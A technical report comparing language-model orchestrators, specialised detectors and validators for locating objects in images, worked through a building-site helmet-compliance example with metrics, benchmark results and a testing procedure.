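# Language-model agents that direct specialised detectors and validators, and how dividing the work affects reliability

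## The three roles: orchestrator, detector and validator

Language-model agents that direct specialised vision models divide the work of answering a question about an image among several programs. In this report, the orchestrator is a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text. It interprets the request, calls other models to find things in the image, and gives the answer. A detector is a specialised vision model that returns the locations of objects, as boxes or as masks that mark an object's exact pixels. The term here includes segmentation models, which produce the masks. A validator, which can be another model, a fixed rule or a person, accepts, rejects or sends back a proposed result. The alternative to this arrangement is direct prediction, in which the language model gives the answer or the coordinates itself, without external tools.

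The usual reason for the split is that language models cope better with loosely worded requests, while detectors have been better at localisation, which means marking where something is in an image with a point, box or mask. In *Object detection with multimodal large vision-language models*, a review of work from 2022 to 2025, Sapkota and Karkee (2025) expected language models to match conventional detectors soon, but still recommended hybrids that combine language models' use of context with detectors' spatial precision.

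The example throughout is the task of finding every worker without a helmet in photographs of a building site. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) describes a system that attempts this without a language model. It runs a face detector and a helmet detector, and counts any face without a matching helmet as a worker without one. This method is easy to check, but it misses workers with their backs to the camera and works only for this task. Distance also makes the task harder. *AVA-VLM* (2026), a study of wide-view site monitoring, focuses on missing protective equipment partly because the workers concerned are often small or far away.

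### One photograph, step by step

An invented example photograph, 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high, shows six workers. Three wear helmets. The three who don't are a man at a cement mixer near the camera, a man on a distant roof, and a woman carrying her helmet under her arm. A reflective jacket hangs on a scaffold pole.

The orchestrator receives the photograph, the request and a tool schema, which is the developer's description of the available tools in the model's prompt. Here the schema lists one tool, a detector that takes a short phrase and returns scored boxes. Because the orchestrator cannot run the detector itself, it writes a structured line of text naming the tool and the phrase "person". The surrounding program reads that line, runs the detector, and adds the boxes to the conversation as text. The orchestrator then calls the detector again with "helmet" and gets four boxes, one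 of them under the woman's arm.

A simple rule then joins the two lists by marking a person as having a helmet if the centre of a helmet lies inside that person's box. People without a match go to the validator, a model that confirms or rejects each candidate using an enlarged crop.

| Box returned for "person" | Score | Helmet rule | Validator | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at the mixer | 0.91 | no helmet | accepts | no helmet |
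| Jacket on the pole | 0.62 | no helmet | rejects | not a person |
| Man on the roof | 0.48 | no helmet | accepts | no helmet |
| Woman with helmet under arm | 0.88 | helmet | never checks | no helmet |
| Three other workers | 0.90 or more | helmet | never checks | helmet |

The orchestrator reports that two workers lack helmets and attaches their boxes, but the true number is three. The validator removed the jacket but could not recover the woman, because the matching rule had already cleared her. Checking proposed results can only remove errors among them, so finding what is missing requires a different check that looks at the whole image again.

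Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, describe a similar real system for video from body-worn and wall-mounted cameras. It starts with YOLO11, a detector with a fixed list of classes, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on five collections of labelled images of sites and protective equipment. The detector keeps every box that scores above 0.15. They chose this low cut-off because they considered a missed violation worse than a false alarm, which a later stage can reject. SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta, tightens the boxes, and the centre rule assigns equipment to workers. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal language model, then checks the result, using a prompt that includes the detector's findings as text such as "person=0.91 helmet=0.42". Its instructions are to treat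 a score of 0.70 or more as strong evidence and to verify scores between 0.40 and 0.69 visually.

The steps always run in the same order, so the language model here is a validator and hardly an orchestrator, though one model can hold more than one role. Sriram and colleagues report 12% better precision than with a single prompt to the same model, but the figure comes from their own informal review of the same twelve videos they used to develop the system, so it justifies little more than testing the idea.

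In direct prediction, the language model receives only the photograph and the request. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried this with versions of the Molmo and Qwen models. Some of its prompts asked whether anyone in the picture lacked basic protective equipment, and another asked for an object's centre and size as fractions of the image. This approach has an advantage on the invented photograph, because whether a helmet is on a head or under an arm depends on the whole scene. A model that takes in the whole picture does not need the centre rule that failed on the woman. However, direct prediction produces no list of intermediate boxes and usually no scores.

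### Coordinates as text, boxes with scores

A language model writes a bounding box as it writes any other output, one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* documents the format for the Gemini models as four numbers, in the order top, left, bottom, right, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. For the man at the mixer, the model might write [250, 400, 500, 500]. A few lines of ordinary code convert these numbers to pixels. The top edge is at 250 × 1,200 / 1,000 = 300 and the left edge at 400 × 1,600 / 1,000 = 640, and the same calculation puts the bottom edge at 600 and the right edge at 800.

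One step on that scale is 1.6 pixels across in this photograph. If the head of the man on the roof is 16 pixels wide, it covers ten steps, and a three-step error cuts off nearly a third of it, though nobody would notice the same error on the man at the mixer. *An Architecture-Led Hybrid Report on Body Language Detection Project* (2025), writing about Qwen2.5-VL, calls this method of producing boxes powerful because one prompt can be used to request both boxes and judgements about their contents, but fragile because the coordinates are still generated text. For example, a program that reads the first coordinate as the left edge will draw Gemini's box in the wrong place and report no error.

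Google's format gives each box a label but no score. A developer can request a confidence between 0 and 1 beside the coordinates, as *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model generates this number as text, like the coordinates, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that boxes marked 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In the same study, structured prompts that spelled out the steps improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points over simply asking the model to detect the object and return its coordinates.

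Detectors are built to produce scores. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-vocabulary detector, which a user prompts with words and which has no fixed list of classes. A set of learned "object queries" each propose a region and estimate how well it matches the phrase. A separate component estimates whether the phrase applies anywhere in the image, and the final score is the product of the two estimates. If the image-wide estimate for "person" is 0.96 and the query for the man on the roof gives 0.50, his box gets 0.48. If the builder sets the cut-off at 0.5, the detector drops the man's box and keeps the jacket.

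### Scoring a set of boxes

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two boxes or masks agree. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator drew the box for the man at the mixer 32 pixels to the right of the one given above. Both boxes are 160 by 300 pixels, so IoU = 38,400 / (48,000 + 48,000 − 38,400) = 0.67. An evaluator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and counts a reported box as correct if its IoU with a real object is at least that high.

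Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall the share of real objects that are reported. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For the photograph, assuming every correct box passes the IoU threshold:

- Precision after the validator: 2 / 2 = 1.00. Before it, with the jacket included: 2 / 3 = 0.67.
- Recall, before and after: 2 / 3 = 0.67.
- F1 after the validator: 2 × 1.00 × 0.67 / (1.00 + 0.67) = 0.80. Before it: 0.67.

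With a cut-off of 0.5 and no validator, the system would report the man at the mixer and the jacket, for a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.40. This is the argument for using a low cut-off followed by a check, though it assumes the validator makes no mistakes.

Average precision (AP) does not depend on a choice of cut-off. The boxes are ranked from highest score to lowest, and AP is the average of the precision at each real object found, with zero for each object missed. Here the order is mixer (right), jacket (wrong), roof (right), and the woman is missed, so AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.56. If the jacket had scored lowest, AP would have been 0.67. The mean of AP over several classes is called mAP.

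Published F1 figures are not always comparable. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) counted a box as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5, whereas Carion and colleagues later averaged F1 over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.67 passes under the first rule but at only four of the ten thresholds in the second.

AP and F1 also deal poorly with photographs in which everyone wears a helmet. Correctly reporting nobody does not raise F1, but a false report lowers it. Carion and colleagues point out that AP does not measure whether the scores are usable at a fixed cut-off, and that noise dominates the average when there are tens of thousands of phrases, most of which occur once in the test. Their replacement, cgF1, counts only predictions that score above 0.5 and multiplies two quantities. The first, pmF1, is the F1 computed from counts pooled over all images that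 contain the object. The second, the image-level Matthews correlation, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the model judges whether the object is present.

If 50 of 100 site photographs show a bareheaded worker, and the system reports one in 45 of those and in 5 of the others, the correlation is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / 2,500 = 0.80, where the denominator is the square root of 50 × 50 × 50 × 50. With a pmF1 of 0.75, cgF1 = 100 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 60. SAM 3 scores about 100 × 0.66 × 0.82, or 54, on the most carefully annotated part of its benchmark, where 84% of the image-and-phrase pairs have nothing to find. Carion and colleagues report a human score of 72.8 on the same part, which is below 100 because people disagree about what a phrase covers and where an object ends.

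### What reliability means here

Reliability in this report covers five things, and a system can do well on some and badly on others. The answer should be correct, and so should the locations the system marks. If a photograph shows three workers without helmets and the system boxes two of them plus a worker wearing one, its count is right but it sends the site manager to the wrong person. The system should also rarely report objects that are absent. On a well-run site, where most photographs contain no violation, such false reports may be most of what a user sees.

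The system should also give the same result each time it processes the same photograph. Language models often choose tokens partly at random, and developers reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, though some variation remains. Splitting the work helps only partly, because a detector with fixed weights returns practically the same boxes for the same image and phrase, but an orchestrator that sends "helmet" on one run and "hard hat" on the next may well get different boxes.

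Finally, the system should keep a record that someone can check. Sriram and colleagues' system requires a reasoning field in the output and links each hazard to a numbered video frame. The frame, boxes and scores are firmer evidence than the reasoning, which is more text from the model and may read well even when the finding is wrong. Gupta and Kembhavi offer some evidence that studying such records helps. Their system displayed the output of every step, and after people studied the failures and reworded their instructions, F1 on a task of locating and naming objects rose from 63.7 to 75.7. They based the changes on those same failures, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller.

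### Where the split came from

The first systems of this kind left all image processing to specialised models because the language model could not see images. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, connected ChatGPT, then text-only, to 22 vision models and had it refer to images by file name. They argued that training a multimodal model would take a great deal of data and computing, and might have to be repeated for each new kind of input. Because a model that cannot see images may invent their content, they instructed ChatGPT not to do so and to stay faithful to the tools' output. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MM-REACT*, used a similar scheme in which the detector returned each box as text, with an object name followed by four coordinates. They acknowledged that the vision models could be wrong, or that the one a question needed could be missing. Shen, Song and colleagues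 (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, gave ChatGPT more of the work by letting it plan the subtasks and choose a model for each from the public Hugging Face collection, based on the models' written descriptions. Human judges approved 91% of GPT-3.5's plans for 130 requests and 94% of its model choices, but only 63% of the requests succeeded.

Two other groups had the language model write a program. In Gupta and Kembhavi's VisProg, GPT-3 wrote a short script from the question alone, without the image, and the script called the vision models. To say whether a truck is left or right of the people wearing helmets, the program locates those people, crops the area to one side and asks a question-answering model whether a truck is in it. Gupta and Kembhavi chose this approach because requests vary endlessly and nobody could collect training data for each kind. The gain on a set of multi-step questions was modest,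 50.5% against 47.8% for the question-answering model alone, and required a vote over five runs. In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, produce ordinary Python. They wanted arithmetic and logic to run as code, and they objected that nobody can audit the steps of a single end-to-end model to find where an answer went wrong. Their tools included a detector and a function that checks whether an object has a given property, which is close to a validator. On RefCOCO, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, the system reached 72.0% against 55.0% for its detector alone, while models trained for that kind of task reached 94%.

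By 2024 the leading language models could take in images, and the reason for using tools changed, because these models recognised objects well but located them poorly. *DetToolChain* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps localisation inside the language model and uses no detector. Its toolkit enlarges regions, draws rulers and a compass over the image, marks the boxes proposed so far and prompts the model to verify them, while GPT-4V still writes the coordinates. Outsiders could not fine-tune a closed model like GPT-4V, but a ruler lets it read a position off the image instead of guessing. Wu, Wang and colleagues report improvements of 20% to 50% on the main detection measures over GPT-4V and Gemini without the toolkit. Enlarging a region without a specialised detector is now a common standalone tool, which later sections call crop-and-zoom.

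*A Multimodal Chain of Tools for Described Object Detection* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2024) took the opposite approach, using a detector to locate objects and a language model to reason about complicated descriptions. It reports significant gains, without extra training, on D3, a benchmark that *Described Object Detection* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) introduced for requests longer than a class name. Some D3 descriptions specify that something is absent, such as a dog that nobody is holding by a leash, and "a worker without a helmet" is a similar request. Later work follows both approaches. *Chain-of-caption* (2026) gives a language model extra visual and textual context from tools and reports box accuracy more than 20% higher at IoU thresholds above 0.7, which exclude roughly placed boxes. In SAM 3 Agent (Carion and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes queries for a detector and inspects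 the masks it returns.

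## Deciding whether to hand localisation to a specialised detector

A builder who delegates localisation must host, update and pay for a second model, and the detector's mistakes pass into the final answer. Builders usually accept this because of four problems with having the language model locate objects itself. Its coordinates, written as text, become long and error-prone when an image holds many objects, its boxes come without usable confidence scores, its results depend on the coordinate format and the image size, and each call is slow and expensive. There was good evidence for all four reasons in 2025, but by October 2026 some had held up much better than others.

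### Crowded images

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from Roboflow, which sells tools for training and running vision models, including detectors. In a post on its blog, *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, Skalski (2026) gives the usual explanation for why language models have trouble with crowded images. Each additional object lengthens the written answer and adds a chance to skip an object, repeat one or get a number wrong. An entry in a typical format takes very roughly 30 tokens, so a tray of 50 pills would need about 1,500. Long answers can also hit an output limit. Hamdi (2026) handled this in *LLMSeg*, a test of whether a language model can segment images unaided, by keeping every object completed before the cutoff and treating the rest as missing.

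Recent models handle crowded images better than this account suggests. Skalski found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, located most of the objects in images of tightly packed pills and eggs. The sample images in Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), a public leaderboard, contain 15 to 50 objects each, and the best models average about 85 mAP@50 (mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5) over the whole benchmark.

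In *LMM-Det*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already traced much of the problem to the model proposing too few boxes, rather than to length. They trained LLaVA-7B, a small open language model, on the same detection data as a conventional detector and at nearly the same image resolution. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, the language model reached an AP of 38.7 and the detector reached 49.2. The largest difference was in recall, 50.5 against 70.9 when each could propose up to 100 boxes. COCO's annotators had marked about seven objects per image and left others unmarked, and the trained model also wrote about seven boxes per image. Conventional detectors begin with a fixed pool of candidates, 300 in one well-known design and 900 in another, so they can't stop early in this way. If the model learns how many boxes to write from its training data, different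 data can change that number, which would help explain why crowds became less of an obstacle so quickly.

### Missing confidence scores

Without scores, a builder cannot set a low cut-off and let a validator reject the surplus boxes. Li and colleagues tried to recover a score by averaging the probabilities that the model assigned to its coordinate tokens, but the averages were too similar to separate good boxes from bad ones. They then trained the model to write a score after each box, using 1 for boxes drawn by people and a conventional detector's score for added boxes.

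The missing confidence scores also distort comparisons. Roboflow's sample prompts have the model return only a box and a label. If nothing else ranks the boxes, their order is arbitrary, so the precision at each real object found is on average the overall precision, and AP is about precision times recall. A model with 92% precision and 92% recall would get 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85, close to the leaders' scores. A detector that found the same objects and ranked its errors last would score higher.

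Hamdi asked Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash for a confidence with each box. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its boxes had an AP of 79.3 against 79.6 for SAM 3 on LVIS, a collection with about 1,200 classes, and 87.4 against 79.5 on COCO. These results suggest that the confidences ranked the boxes well. However, AP requires that every class in an image has been queried, and only 48 LVIS images and 62 COCO images in the samples met that condition. A fixed cut-off also needs confidences that match how often the boxes are correct, and Hamdi did not test that, so confidence scores remain a sound reason to use a detector.

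### Coordinate format and image size

The coordinate format that produces the best boxes differs between language models. Skalski got the best boxes from the GPT-5.6 models by requesting pixel positions with the left edge first, and from Gemini 3.5 Flash by requesting the format that Google documents. Using the wrong format lowered the GPT-5.6 models' mAP by about 15 points.

Part of such a loss can come from swapped axes. If a program reads Gemini's box for the man at the mixer as if the left edge came first, it draws a box 400 pixels wide and 120 high instead of 160 wide and 300 high. The two boxes share 19,200 pixels, so IoU = 19,200 / 76,800 = 0.25, and a correct detection counts as both a false report and a miss. Instructions do not reliably prevent this. Hamdi found that Gemini models told to put the horizontal coordinate first still swapped the axes on some images with several objects.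 Hamdi instead asked each model family for its usual order and converted it in code. This fix takes little work, but the builder has to repeat it for every new model.

Image size is harder to work around. In a few of Skalski's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol placed boxes in straight rows or evenly spaced groups that had little to do with the objects. OpenAI confirmed that the model becomes less stable on images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much text the model generates before it answers. Raising the effort helps but makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Skalski recommends resizing or cropping, but resizing a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph to 1,600 by 1,200 shrinks a 40-pixel head to 16 pixels, and cropping multiplies the calls. Detectors have input sizes too, and the one in Li and colleagues' comparison works at 640 by 640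 pixels, which would leave about six pixels of that head. Image size is therefore more a reason to test both options on full-size photographs than to prefer the detector.

### Cost and delay

Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects on an H200 data-centre processor. Hamdi measured a median of 2 seconds on an RTX-class graphics card, and priced SAM 3 at a commercial host's rate of $0.0043 per image-phrase pair. The table compares these figures with those for language models. Its last two rows are for LLMSeg, Hamdi's pipeline, in which the language model traces outlines in many steps.

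| System | Output | Seconds per image | Dollars per 1,000 images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, one phrase | masks | 2 | 4.30 | Hamdi |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, low effort | boxes | 14 | 5.10 | Roboflow |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | boxes | 24 | 27 | Roboflow |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | boxes | 11 | 50 | Roboflow |
| LLMSeg with Gemini 3.7 Flash | masks | 153 | 15.60 | Hamdi |
| LLMSeg with GPT-6 Astra | masks | 218 | 324 | Hamdi |

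The rows come from different images, so only large differences mean much. Roboflow computed its costs from measured token counts, whereas Hamdi's LLMSeg figures are minimums because they leave out the reasoning tokens that several providers charge for. The detector is clearly faster. It is no longer clearly cheaper for boxes, since GPT-6.1 Terra returns boxes for a whole list of classes for little more than a hosted SAM 3 charges for one phrase. A detector on the builder's own hardware may still be much cheaper at high volume. The detector is also still cheaper for masks, because a language model needs many calls to trace outlines in text.

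In a delegating system, the orchestrator usually still reads the image, so the builder pays for both the orchestrator and the detector. Delegation saves money only if it lets the builder use a cheaper language model or skip calls.

### The case against delegating

SAM 3 accepts short noun phrases, and Carion and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design it for long descriptions or for requests that need reasoning. Hamdi tested this limit on the 200 validation images of ReasonSeg, a benchmark whose requests describe an object by its role, such as the container someone would use next for hot water when making tea. Given the full request, SAM 3 had a mean IoU of 13.1, against 69.6 for LLMSeg with Gemini 3.7 Flash. This shows that a detector alone cannot replace the language model when requests vary. It is weak evidence about delegation, because an orchestrator would first translate the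 request into a phrase, and SAM 3 directed by a language model scored 72.4 on the same images.

A builder who relies on direct prediction can also get better boxes when a provider releases a new model, without labelling images or training anything, but newer models are not always better. In Hamdi's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.7 points below its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Providers can also change the model behind an existing name. A builder who keeps a copy of a detector's weights can reproduce last year's boxes exactly, which matters a good deal for a safety record that someone may have to defend later.

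### How the gap moved

In late 2025, Carion and colleagues measured 14.4 cgF1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55.7 for the specialised detector SAM 3 on the boxes of SA-Co/Gold, the most carefully annotated part of their benchmark. They prompted Gemini with the template from Google's own segmentation demonstration and retried whenever a reply could not be parsed, so the prompting was not careless.

Most of the gap between Gemini and SAM 3 came from judging whether the object was present. For masks, where Carion and colleagues give both parts of the cgF1 score, Gemini had a pmF1 of 46.1, which measures localisation, and an image-level correlation of 0.29, which measures judgement of presence. SAM 3 had 66.1 and 0.82. Gemini's cgF1 of 13 would have risen to about 38 (100 × 0.461 × 0.82) with SAM 3's judgement of presence, but only to about 19 (100 × 0.661 × 0.29) with SAM 3's localisation.

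Roboflow's figures for 2026 appear to rise steeply. In July, Skalski reported 13.8 mAP@50 for GPT-5.5, 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44.7 and 43.3 for two smaller models in the same family as Sol. On October 26, the leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Argon at 85.1 with high reasoning effort and GPT-6.1 Terra at 84.7 with low effort.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the one from SA-Co/Gold. SA-Co/Gold is scored with cgF1, which includes stricter IoU thresholds, and most of its phrases name objects that are absent from the image. Roboflow's headline score counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Roboflow's prompts also list the classes to look for, and every sample image contains some of them. GPT-6.1 Terra's score falls from 84.7 to 63.6 when averaged over the thresholds that cgF1 uses.

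Even the July and October scores are only loosely comparable. They use the same measure, but the benchmark was still unreleased in July, and Roboflow does not state that the images stayed the same. The wording of the prompt may also have changed. The October samples request coordinates in Gemini's order, which Skalski had found to be wrong for GPT-5.6. If every model received that prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra's score of 84.7 is even more impressive. These differences leave the size of the change uncertain, though not its direction.

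Roboflow has no obvious motive to favour language models, since its commercial interest lies partly in detectors and its leaderboard page recommends a fine-tuned detector for precise boxes around a fixed set of objects. The bigger drawback is that the leaderboard includes no detector, so a builder cannot tell from a score of 85 whether language models that predict boxes directly have caught up with detectors. That requires a comparison on the same images, which Hamdi provides.

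### Outlines traced by a language model

LLMSeg (Hamdi, October 2026) produces masks in three stages, using a general-purpose language model and ordinary geometry code, without a segmentation model or additional training.

In the first step, the model receives the image and the request and returns a box, a confidence and a short description of the shape for each matching object. Later steps don't recover any object it misses here. In the second step, it traces all the objects in one call by listing control points, which set the shape of a smooth closed curve called a B-spline. The curve is C(u) = Σ Bᵢ(u) pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the control points and each weight Bᵢ(u) is above zero only along a short stretch, so a misplaced point bends only its part of the outline. For objects with straight edges, the model can choose a polygon instead. The program then moves any part of the curve outside the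 object's box back to the edge of the box and fills the inside to make the mask.

In the third stage, the program draws the mask over the photograph and shows it to the model, which marks small regions where the mask should grow or shrink and traces a correction in each. The process repeats, so one pass could add a strip of pixels that the next removes. To prevent this, the program records how often the passes have agreed about each pixel and makes pixels with more agreement harder to change. It stops after eight passes, or earlier if three passes in a row each change less than 0.5% of the area of the object boxes.

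Hamdi follows one request, for the spare wheel of a car, through all the stages. The model placed 24 control points around the wheel, but the outline included part of a black fender that hid the wheel's lower left side, and the IoU was 84.1%. The first correction removed a piece of fender equal to 9.4% of the wheel's area, and the final mask reached an IoU of 91.9%.

Hamdi ran LLMSeg with Gemini 3.7 Flash and SAM 3 alone on the same images:

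| Test | Measure | LLMSeg | SAM 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-100VL, 100 small specialist datasets | box AP | 31.4 | 14.2 |
| ODinW13, 13 varied datasets | box AP | 57.2 | 51.5 |
| LVIS | cgF1 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| LVIS | mask AP | 47.2 | 62.2 |
| COCO | cgF1 | 56.1 | 52.4 |
| COCO | mask AP | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| SA-Co/Gold | cgF1 | 36.4 | 45.4 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | mean IoU over classes | 53.3 | 63.7 |

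LLMSeg's lead is largest on RF-100VL, which includes aerial, medical and industrial images. Carion and colleagues attribute SAM 3's weakness there to specialised class names that it doesn't handle, and it does considerably better with a few labelled examples. RF-100VL has also been public since 2025, so newer language models may have seen some of its images in training. The ODinW13 result is less certain than it looks, because Carion and colleagues report 61.0 for SAM 3, which is well above the 51.5 in Hamdi's run and also above LLMSeg's score.

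SAM 3 is the better choice where exact edges matter. At an IoU threshold of 0.9, LLMSeg's mask AP is 16.4 on both LVIS and COCO, while SAM 3 has 42.5 and 24.3. These figures come from the 48 and 62 images mentioned earlier, but SAM 3 also did better on Cityscapes, which Hamdi ran in full. The gap there was largest on ground surfaces without clear outlines. LLMSeg also failed on thin structures such as blood vessels in the retina. These weaknesses matter little to a site manager who only needs a box around each worker without a hard hat.

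SA-Co/Gold matters more to that manager. LLMSeg and SAM 3 located objects equally well on it, with pmF1 scores of 55.4 and 55.2. Dividing cgF1 by pmF1 gives an image-level correlation of about 0.66 for LLMSeg and 0.82 for SAM 3, so SAM 3's whole advantage comes from judging better whether the object is present. In Hamdi's examples of absent objects, the scene contains the general kind of thing requested but not the particular one. A system looking for a worker without a helmet faces the same problem in a photograph where every worker wears one. On LVIS and COCO, where the absent classes are ordinary object names, LLMSeg judged presence better than SAM 3.

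The same benchmarks show the change over a year more fairly than Roboflow's scores do. On RF-100VL, Carion and colleagues measured 11.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.2 for SAM 3 in 2025. LLMSeg reached 30.4 before the refinement stage. On the masks of SA-Co/Gold, Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed SAM 3 by 41 points in 2025, and LLMSeg trailed it by 9 in 2026. Hamdi used a sample of 2,500 image-and-phrase pairs and one of the three sets of annotations, whereas Carion and colleagues scored each model on its best match among the three. These differences probably explain why SAM 3 scored lower in Hamdi's run, and they make the two gaps only roughly comparable.

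### Twenty-one models in the same pipeline

To test how far these results depend on Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hamdi ran the pipeline with 21 language models from six developers on the 200 ReasonSeg images, allowing up to 12 correction passes. Before any correction, the first traced outline had a mean IoU of 13.4 with the weakest model, GLM 4.6V from December 2025, and 74.2 with the strongest, GPT-6 Astra from September 2026. Because the images and code stayed the same, the scores also give a cleaner record of progress. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 from March scored 35.4, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 61.2 and GPT-6 Astra 74.2.

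Published benchmarks predicted the models' ranking poorly. Hamdi compared the final scores with average public results in four areas and found rank correlations of 0.43 for reasoning and knowledge, 0.36 for vision, 0.21 for software engineering and −0.05 for tool use, none of them statistically significant. Claude Opus 5, which scores 96.0 on a well-known coding test, came fourteenth, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B came seventh. Price was also a poor predictor. GPT-6 Astra cost about 21 times as much per image as the runner-up, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and scored 3.5 points higher.

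The correction stage raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by 3.7 points but lowered the scores of 11 of the 21 models, including GPT-5.4 (by 8.3 points) and GPT-6 Astra (by 1.2). A model that misplaces the small regions moves the mask off the object during its passes. Qwen3 VL 235B instead failed by giving no usable reply on 49% of the images.

### Language models trained to locate objects

Instead of choosing between a general-purpose language model and a specialised detector, developers can train a language model further to produce good boxes. Li and colleagues did this with LMM-Det in July 2025, using a model that is small by today's standards. They added boxes from a conventional detector to COCO's incomplete annotations so that the model would learn to write longer lists, and they asked it about one class at a time. Asking about each class separately raised AP from 44.2 to 47.5 and recall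 from 56.0 to 63.6. The strongest conventional detector in their comparison, which had supplied some of LMM-Det's training labels, had an AP of 57.3. LMM-Det took about four seconds per image, and a version also retrained on general conversation fell from 78.5 to 74.1 on a question-answering test.

Jiang and colleagues' Rex-Omni treats detection as next-point prediction, writing the corners of boxes one after another as points in a sequence. Hamdi describes its training as ordinary training on correct answers followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. Its dedicated coordinate tokens shorten the output because a single token can stand for a whole coordinate. Li and colleagues had found plain text more accurate than added tokens of this kind, so the benefit of such tokens seems to depend on the rest of the training.

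*Jag* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes the box directly instead of writing its coordinates as text. It adds a small network to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model. The network takes the model's internal state at the last input token and outputs the centre, width and height of the box. Training penalises the error in those four numbers and 1 − GIoU, where GIoU is IoU minus the share of the smallest rectangle enclosing the predicted and true boxes that neither one covers. Unlike plain IoU, GIoU still indicates which way to move a box that misses the object entirely. Training only the added network scored more than 60 points lower than training it together with the language model.

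Jag takes 66 milliseconds per request, nearly 20 times faster than the original model. On three standard tests of finding a described object, 88.3% of its boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or better. LocateAnything, a specialised model that predicts coordinates in parallel, scored 88.0% and took 3.6 times as long. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same small model to write coordinates as text, it was 0.5 to 1.4 points more accurate than Jag, so dropping the text made the model faster but slightly less accurate. Jag's limits are serious for a task like helmet checking. It returns exactly one box for each description, so it cannot list six workers or report that there are none. The test files also contained no object smaller than 1% of the image, and the head of the man on the roof is only 16 pixels wide.

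### Comparing the options on one's own images

Published results vary with the type of image, the model and the month, so builders have to run their own tests. Two hundred labelled images are enough for a first answer, and testing in the following order avoids the most common mistakes.

1. Collect images from the real stream, including many with nothing to find, and label them before running any model. Set aside about 50 more for choosing prompts and cut-offs. Note which images are crowded, which have very small objects and which come with unusual requests.

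2. Test the coordinate format first. Give each language model a picture with one object well away from the centre, draw the returned box and look at it. Then use the format that works for that model and convert it in code.

3. Run direct prediction with all classes in one request and again with one class per request. Send the photographs at full size and resized to below 2,000 pixels on each side. Keep the version that does best on the set-aside images.

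4. Run the detector with plain phrases, and choose its cut-off on the set-aside images too. If the language model gives no scores, compare precision, recall and F1 instead of AP, at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. The second shows whether the boxes are loose. GPT-6 Astra's 82.1 on Roboflow's leaderboard falls to 63.8 at 0.75.

5. Report false alarms on the empty images separately. No false alarm in 100 such images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Count replies that the program cannot read as failures, and give their number.

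6. Repeat each run three times, and compare the systems image by image. In Hamdi's study, 200 images left an uncertainty of about four points either way on a single model's score, while repeated runs of one setup varied by 0.1 to 1.3 points. To judge a difference between two systems, draw 200 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the difference, and do this 2,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the test has not separated them.

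7. Compute the cost per image as the number of detector passes times the price of a pass, plus, for each language-model call, input tokens times their price and output tokens times theirs. Reasoning tokens count as output. For 10,000 site photographs a day, the October figures give about $51 for GPT-6.1 Terra, $270 for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and $86 for a hosted SAM 3 with the two phrases "person" and "helmet". On one local card at 2 seconds per phrase, SAM 3 would need about 11 hours.

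8. Measure delay as the median and the slowest 5% of replies. Fourteen seconds is unimportant in a nightly report but may be too long for an alarm at the site gate.

If the answer differs between the groups noted in the first step, the builder can send only the crowded photographs to the detector and let the language model handle the rest. The record should include the exact model names and the date, because the test needs repeating whenever a provider replaces a model.

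## Choosing the detector and wording its query

A builder who delegates localisation has to choose a detector and decide what words, if any, the orchestrator sends to it. A detector trained on the builder's own labels needs no careful wording, but wording strongly affects the results of a detector whose target is specified only by text.

### Three kinds of detector

Fixed-class detectors include the YOLO11 model in Sriram and colleagues' system and RF-DETR, which Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues built at Roboflow (*RF-DETR*, 2025). These detectors take no text query, so the orchestrator cannot word one badly, but a site manager who also wants to find missing gloves needs new labels and new training. With an open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO, OWLv2 or SAM 3, the orchestrator only needs to add a query for gloves.

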